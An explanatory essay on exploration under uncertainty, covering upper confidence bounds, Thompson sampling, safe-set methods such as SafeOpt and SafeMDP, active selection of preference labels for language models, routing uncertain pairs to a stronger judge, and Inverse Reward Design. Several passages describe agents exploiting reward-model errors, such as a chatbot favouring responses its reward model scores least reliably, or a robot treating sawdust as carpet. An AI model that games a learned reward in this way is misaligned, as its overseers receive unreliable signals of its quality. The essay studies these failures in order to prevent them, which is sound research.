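An agent that can collect new data has a reason to be optimistic and add a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates, where a pessimistic agent would subtract a penalty. The bonus leads the agent to try options it knows little about and learn how good they are.

### One uncertainty, two signs

Suppose a plant has run at setting A for years and its yield there is 7, with negligible uncertainty. The value estimate for an untried setting B is 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2.

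| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 7 | 6.5 | A |
| Estimate minus one standard deviation | 7 | 4.5 | A |
| Estimate plus one standard deviation | 7 | 8.5 | B |

The last rule is an upper confidence bound. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, instead draws one plausible value for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. If the error at B is normally distributed, it chooses B about 40% of the time, which is the probability that B is better. An agent with an ensemble can do this by picking one member at random and following its estimates. A curiosity bonus adds a measure of unfamiliarity, such as the error from random network distillation, to the reward, with a weight the developer chooses. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next state, the agent can get stuck in front of a screen of random static, because the static never becomes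 predictable.

Trying B once lowers the expected yield of that run by 0.5. If a single trial reveals B's yield exactly, the plant can use the better setting from then on, which raises its expected yield per run from 7 to 7.57. On average, the next run therefore makes up for the loss, and the gain over 100 runs is about 57.

This calculation assumes that the agent receives the plant's measured yield. If the agent had only the value estimate, running at B would return 6.5 again, and the agent would have taken the loss from the trial and learned nothing. The calculation also assumes that the plant survives the trial. If a yield below 3 means a runaway reaction that destroys the plant, the chance of that is about 4%, and no later gain makes up for losing the plant.

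Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic and an optimistic reward from one formula. The optimistic reward is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. For the earlier ensemble with eight scores of 3 and two of −1, it is 2.78 when $\beta=1$, while the pessimistic reward is 0.54. They derive the optimistic version as a way to choose a policy, and their method doesn't involve collecting new data. A developer who trained a chatbot on it without collecting labels would favour the responses on which the reward model is least reliable, and nothing would correct the model's errors.

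### Visiting a state doesn't label it

Much of the research on exploration assumes the reward is known. Jung and Stone (2012), in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*, fit Gaussian processes to how a system moves from state to state, and use the uncertainty to send the agent to unexplored states first. They assume the agent already knows the reward function because the reward specifies the goal and comes from outside the environment. This assumption is reasonable for a task like driving a car up a hill. Under it, the agent is uncertain only about where its actions lead, and each visit reduces that uncertainty.

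The acting agent in the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues could correct its mistakes by trying things because its simulator gave the true reward. An agent with a learned reward can't correct the reward model's errors this way. For example, a cleaning robot's reward model, trained on photographs of homes, might give a high score to a workshop floor covered in sawdust because it looks like carpet. The robot can visit the workshop a hundred times and learn exactly how the floor slopes and where the door sticks, but the reward model will still give the sawdust a high score. The value function's error bar will shrink with more visits, but it will measure only how well the robot predicts the reward model's scores. The error will remain until someone looks at the floor and labels it.

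For language models, visiting new states without labeling their rewards provides almost no information. Hahami and colleagues point out that the transitions are deterministic, because the next state is the text so far plus the next word. Only the reward is uncertain, and reducing that uncertainty requires labels.

Exploration needs no labels when the aim is to learn the dynamics. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) describes an optimistic planner for soft robots, which uses whichever model consistent with the data predicts the most informative movement. Averaging over the models would give less weight to states that are hard to reach. The developer still sets the amount of optimism by hand.

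### Expanding a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, addressed the problem of mistakes that can't be undone. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best option on a finite list without ever choosing one whose true value is below a threshold $h$. It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a seed set, with at least one option that is certainly safe.
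2. A Gaussian process gives each option $x$ a confidence interval from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$.
3. The safe set grows to include every option $x'$ with $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for some safe option $x$. Here $d$ is distance and $L$ is the steepest rate at which the value can change.
4. SafeOpt lists the safe options that could expand the set, which are those with $u(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for some $x'$ outside it. It also lists those that could be the best, because their upper bounds are at least as high as every safe option's lower bound.
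5. It measures whichever option on the two lists has the widest interval, then returns to step 2.

Pessimism decides what the agent may do, and optimism decides what is worth measuring.

For example, suppose a plant's yield must stay at 3 or above and changes by at most 0.1 per degree, and its settings are 10 degrees apart. The seed is 170 degrees, where the yield is between 4.5 and 5.5. The lower bound is 1.5 above the limit, so any setting within 15 degrees is safe, which adds 160 and 180. If the yield is close to the upper bound, settings up to 25 degrees away could be safe, so measuring 170 again might add 150 and 190. Suppose the agent instead measures 180 and finds a yield between 5.1 and 5.5, which shows that every setting from there up to 200 is safe. If it then finds a yield between 4.2 and 4.6 at 190 and between 3.4 and 3.8 at 200, even the upper bounds are too low to show that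 210 is safe, and expansion in that direction ends.

The yield might dip to 2.8 at 210 and then climb to 8 at 270, but SafeOpt will never reach the higher yield. Its theorem guarantees only a nearly optimal choice among the options it can reach safely from the seed. In the experiments of *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the region that SafeOpt-style methods could reach didn't contain the true optimum, and a method that relied on a larger seed set did better.

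Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on measurements from spinal stimulation in injured rats. For one film viewer, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the viewer had rated 5 out of 5. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound method's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold for an acceptable rating, while SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all acceptable. In the rat data, where a bad setting is often painful, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings and very rarely chose an unsafe one.

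### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof needs confidence intervals that hold for every option at every step. Their half-width is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ observations could reveal about the function, and $B$ bounds its roughness. (Roughness here is the squared norm of the function in the space that the covariance model defines.) With $t=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations each way. No plant could explore with error bars like that, so in practice people use far narrower ones that the theorem doesn't cover.

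The roughness bound is harder to obtain. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers can't derive it from what they normally know about a machine, and cites experiments in which a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes a version of the method that needs only the steepest slope $L$ and a limit on the noise. Engineers may find a maximum slope easier to estimate, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that this isn't simple either. It presents an algorithm that estimates the roughness from the data and comes with a safety proof.

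Any estimate of this kind requires assuming that the function is about as rough outside the safe set as inside it, because all the measurements come from inside. Zhang's theorem about boreholes is a reason to doubt this assumption. If the yield drops sharply just past the last safe setting, the measurements inside the safe set may show no sign of it.

### Getting back again

SafeOpt can jump from any option to any other, but a robot has to travel between states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore also requires that the agent be able to reach any state it visits, and return from it, through safe states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that could expand the safe set.

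The test of SafeMDP used a model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety limit was 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 steps. One version ignored the need to return and soon got stuck. Another ignored the slope limit, drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe climb. A third obeyed both rules but didn't look for states that would expand the safe set, and it covered only a small part of the area. Four years earlier, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had reported a similar result on Mars data, where the ordinary explorer quickly got stuck in a crater and the safe one covered more ground.

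The rover's intervals extended only 1.41 standard deviations each way. With a normal distribution, the true value is below such an interval about 8% of the time, so the rover's success on this map isn't evidence for the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the covariance model to get both safety and useful exploration. The theorem assumes the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

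### Neural models and real robots

Recent work drops the assumption of known dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a controller that aims for informative states under one favourable model, but its plan must be safe under every model consistent with the data. If the favourable model is wrong, the robot stays safe but ends up in a different state than predicted, and the difference is useful data.

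*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts from a cautious policy that is safe but mediocre, perhaps one trained in a simulator. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it uses the cautious policy. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, it would allow an action with an estimated future cost of 12 but not one with an estimate of 18. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, so the agent gets more freedom as it learns. SOOPER worked on real hardware, and in standard simulated tests it substantially outperformed earlier methods in both safety and reward.

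Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the penalty by drawing a finite set of plausible dynamics models and requiring the policy to be safe in every one. To make the agent explore, they require each trajectory to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than adding exploration bonuses, which they say are hard to tune and can cause too much or too little exploration. If the highest-reward policy already meets this minimum, the agent follows it unchanged.

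Their safety proof needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth everywhere. The number of samples it asks for is

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-k(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables and $B$ bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the starting model. The quantity $e^{-\phi}$ is the chance that a random function from the Gaussian process, for one state variable, stays within the tolerance of its mean. With four state variables, $B=2$, a 5% chance for each variable and $\delta=0.05$, the proof needs about 1.4 billion models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also built a version with an ensemble of neural networks and tested the approach on a robot.

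The proofs in both papers rely on the smoothness assumptions of a Gaussian process, so the safety of the neural versions depends on how accurate their error bars are. Both methods also assume that the reward and the safety cost are known, and model uncertainty only in the dynamics. If the safety cost came from a learned model that rated an unfamiliar hazard as harmless, a robot could drive into it without exceeding its safety budget.

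### Choosing which comparisons to label

Labels cost money, so a developer has to choose which responses to label, much as a mining company has to choose where to drill. Ferreira and Gamerman (2015), in *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling*, use the standard criterion of drilling where a new sample would most reduce the total kriging variance across the region. This can be different from drilling where uncertainty is highest. Suppose a chatbot writes one kind of response half the time and another kind once in a thousand times, and the variance of the score is 1 for the common kind and 4 for the rare kind. If labels could remove all the uncertainty about either kind, labelling the common one would lower the average variance by 0.5, and labelling the rare one would lower it by only 0.004. But further training could make the rare kind common. Ferreira and Gamerman also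 found that the best new sites change substantially if the old ones were chosen for their high values.

A label is worth collecting only if it would reduce epistemic uncertainty. When every member of an ensemble gives the first of two responses a 50% chance of being better, the model will learn little from another label. If half the members give it a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is also 50%, but a label would help show which half is wrong.

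In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) chose which responses to compare by double Thompson sampling, which picks each of the two responses with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. This method reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than random selection, but they updated only the reward model and left the language model fixed. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) used Thompson sampling and updated the language model as well.

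Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) went further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small heads on the reward model estimates the chance that each response would beat each of the others. The annotator then compares the pair on which the heads disagree most. The heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Writing 16 responses to get one label probably adds more compute than the heads do.

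They compared this with three other schedules:

| Schedule | Source of the responses | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Fitted once |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 comparisons | Refitted from scratch on all the data |
| Online | The current policy, random pairs | Updated after every 64 comparisons |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy, pairs with most disagreement | Updated after every 64 comparisons |

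All the schedules that collected labels on the policy's newer responses did much better than the offline one. Periodic refitting works better with shorter periods, but it retrains both models each period, about eight times for 200,000 comparisons. Online updating avoids this repeated retraining, though earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse.

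With chosen pairs, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the result that the offline schedule reached with 200,000. The researchers also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but I put little weight on this because a billion is 5,000 times the size of their largest offline dataset. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the comparisons and judged the final policies. As with the gold model of Gao and colleagues, the results can't show where that model's preferences differ from people's.

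Querying human annotators is also harder than querying a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the most informative questions can be hard to answer, such as whether a very bad outcome is better than an irrelevant one, and that people may not want to wait while a computer chooses a question.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheaper source of labels is a language model that reasons about each comparison before judging it. Such judges are more accurate than ordinary reward models on difficult pairs, but they are slow. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model for most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Their reward model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on only 6,766 comparisons, scores pairs directly.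 This avoids the problem that the overall level of scores for single responses is undetermined.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark built to catch reward models that prefer a particular style, the results were:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | 0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 44.1% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | 68.0% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairs sent | 68.0% | 70.0% | 73.5% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
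| Seconds, most uncertain pairs sent | 518 | 1,113 | 2,200 | 3,007 | 5,642 |
| Seconds, random pairs sent | 518 | 1,093 | 1,979 | 2,615 | 5,642 |

The uncertain pairs took the judge longer, presumably because they were harder, but they were still the better use of judging time. On the ordinary chat questions of another benchmark, RewardBench, the judge alone scored slightly lower than the reward model alone, 95.5% against 95.8%. Sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench's pairs gave 98.3%.

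The gains were much smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a policy this way. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. On a second test, the best policy trained with random routing tied with the best one trained with uncertainty routing. Xu and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to train only the policy, not the reward model, so similar pairs would keep going to the judge. They suggest retraining the reward model on the verdicts as a next step.

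Sending cases to a judge only when the reward model is uncertain misses any error the model is confident about. The judge can also be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that an AI judge should seek further guidance when it is unsure, and that its uncertainty should be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. The paper warns that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

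### Reading a stated reward as evidence

A reward written by hand can fail in the same way as one learned from comparisons, because its designer had particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the situations the designer considered.

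Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and the kinds of ground crossed, with unknown weights $\mathbf{w}$. The designer states weights $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ after checking that they produce good behaviour in a training environment. Let $\tilde{\boldsymbol\phi}$ be the average features of that behaviour. The agent's belief about the true weights is then

$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{w}})\propto P(\mathbf{w})\,\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^\top\tilde{\boldsymbol\phi}}}{Z(\mathbf{w})},$$

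where $\beta$ reflects how carefully the designer chose, and $Z(\mathbf{w})$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have stated.

In their example, a robot's designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava. Lava never appears in training, so its entry in $\tilde{\boldsymbol\phi}$ is zero whatever reward the designer states. Its weight therefore drops out of the fraction, and the agent's belief about lava stays at its prior. The designer gave lava a weight of zero by omission, and the agent doesn't take that zero to mean that lava is harmless. A Bayesian linear head likewise keeps its prior belief about the weight of a feature that no comparison has tested.

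This uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses lava once, and the detour takes 10 steps. If the reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the direct route totals −15, −5 or 5, an average of −5. The detour totals −10, so a robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, and one that can ask questions might ask the designer about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a cautious planner, and in their simulations it avoided the lava more often than a robot that took the stated reward literally.

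The method needs a list of the situations the designer considered, which few designers write down. Computing $Z(\mathbf{w})$ exactly would also require solving the planning problem for every reward the designer could have stated, so the agent has to approximate it from a sample.

### When to act, stay, ask or test

These methods can be combined into a procedure for deciding about a single unfamiliar option. The procedure should use an error bar that the developer has checked on options about as far from the training data.

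1. Act if the option's lower bound is above the upper bound of the best familiar alternative. More information is unlikely to change the choice.
2. Otherwise, ask if someone can judge the option without trying it, and if the answer is worth more than it costs. In the plant example, an engineer who could predict B's yield exactly would be worth up to 0.57 per run.
3. If nobody can judge it in advance, test it on a small scale, provided that the test will measure the true result and that the worst plausible outcome is one the developer can undo. For a plant this might mean a pilot reactor, and for a chatbot a few hundred responses that people read before any user does.
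4. If neither is possible, stay within the data and take the familiar option.

The second and third steps can be swapped. A reversible test that costs pennies is better than a week of an expert's time, and experts can be wrong about things nobody has tried.

The first step is the most exposed to errors that an ensemble's members share. Their agreement makes the interval look narrow, so nobody checks the decision. A developer can guard against this by also sending a small random sample of the confident decisions for labelling. If a sample of 300 contains no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, at least for the policy that produced those decisions. After further training, the developer needs a new sample.
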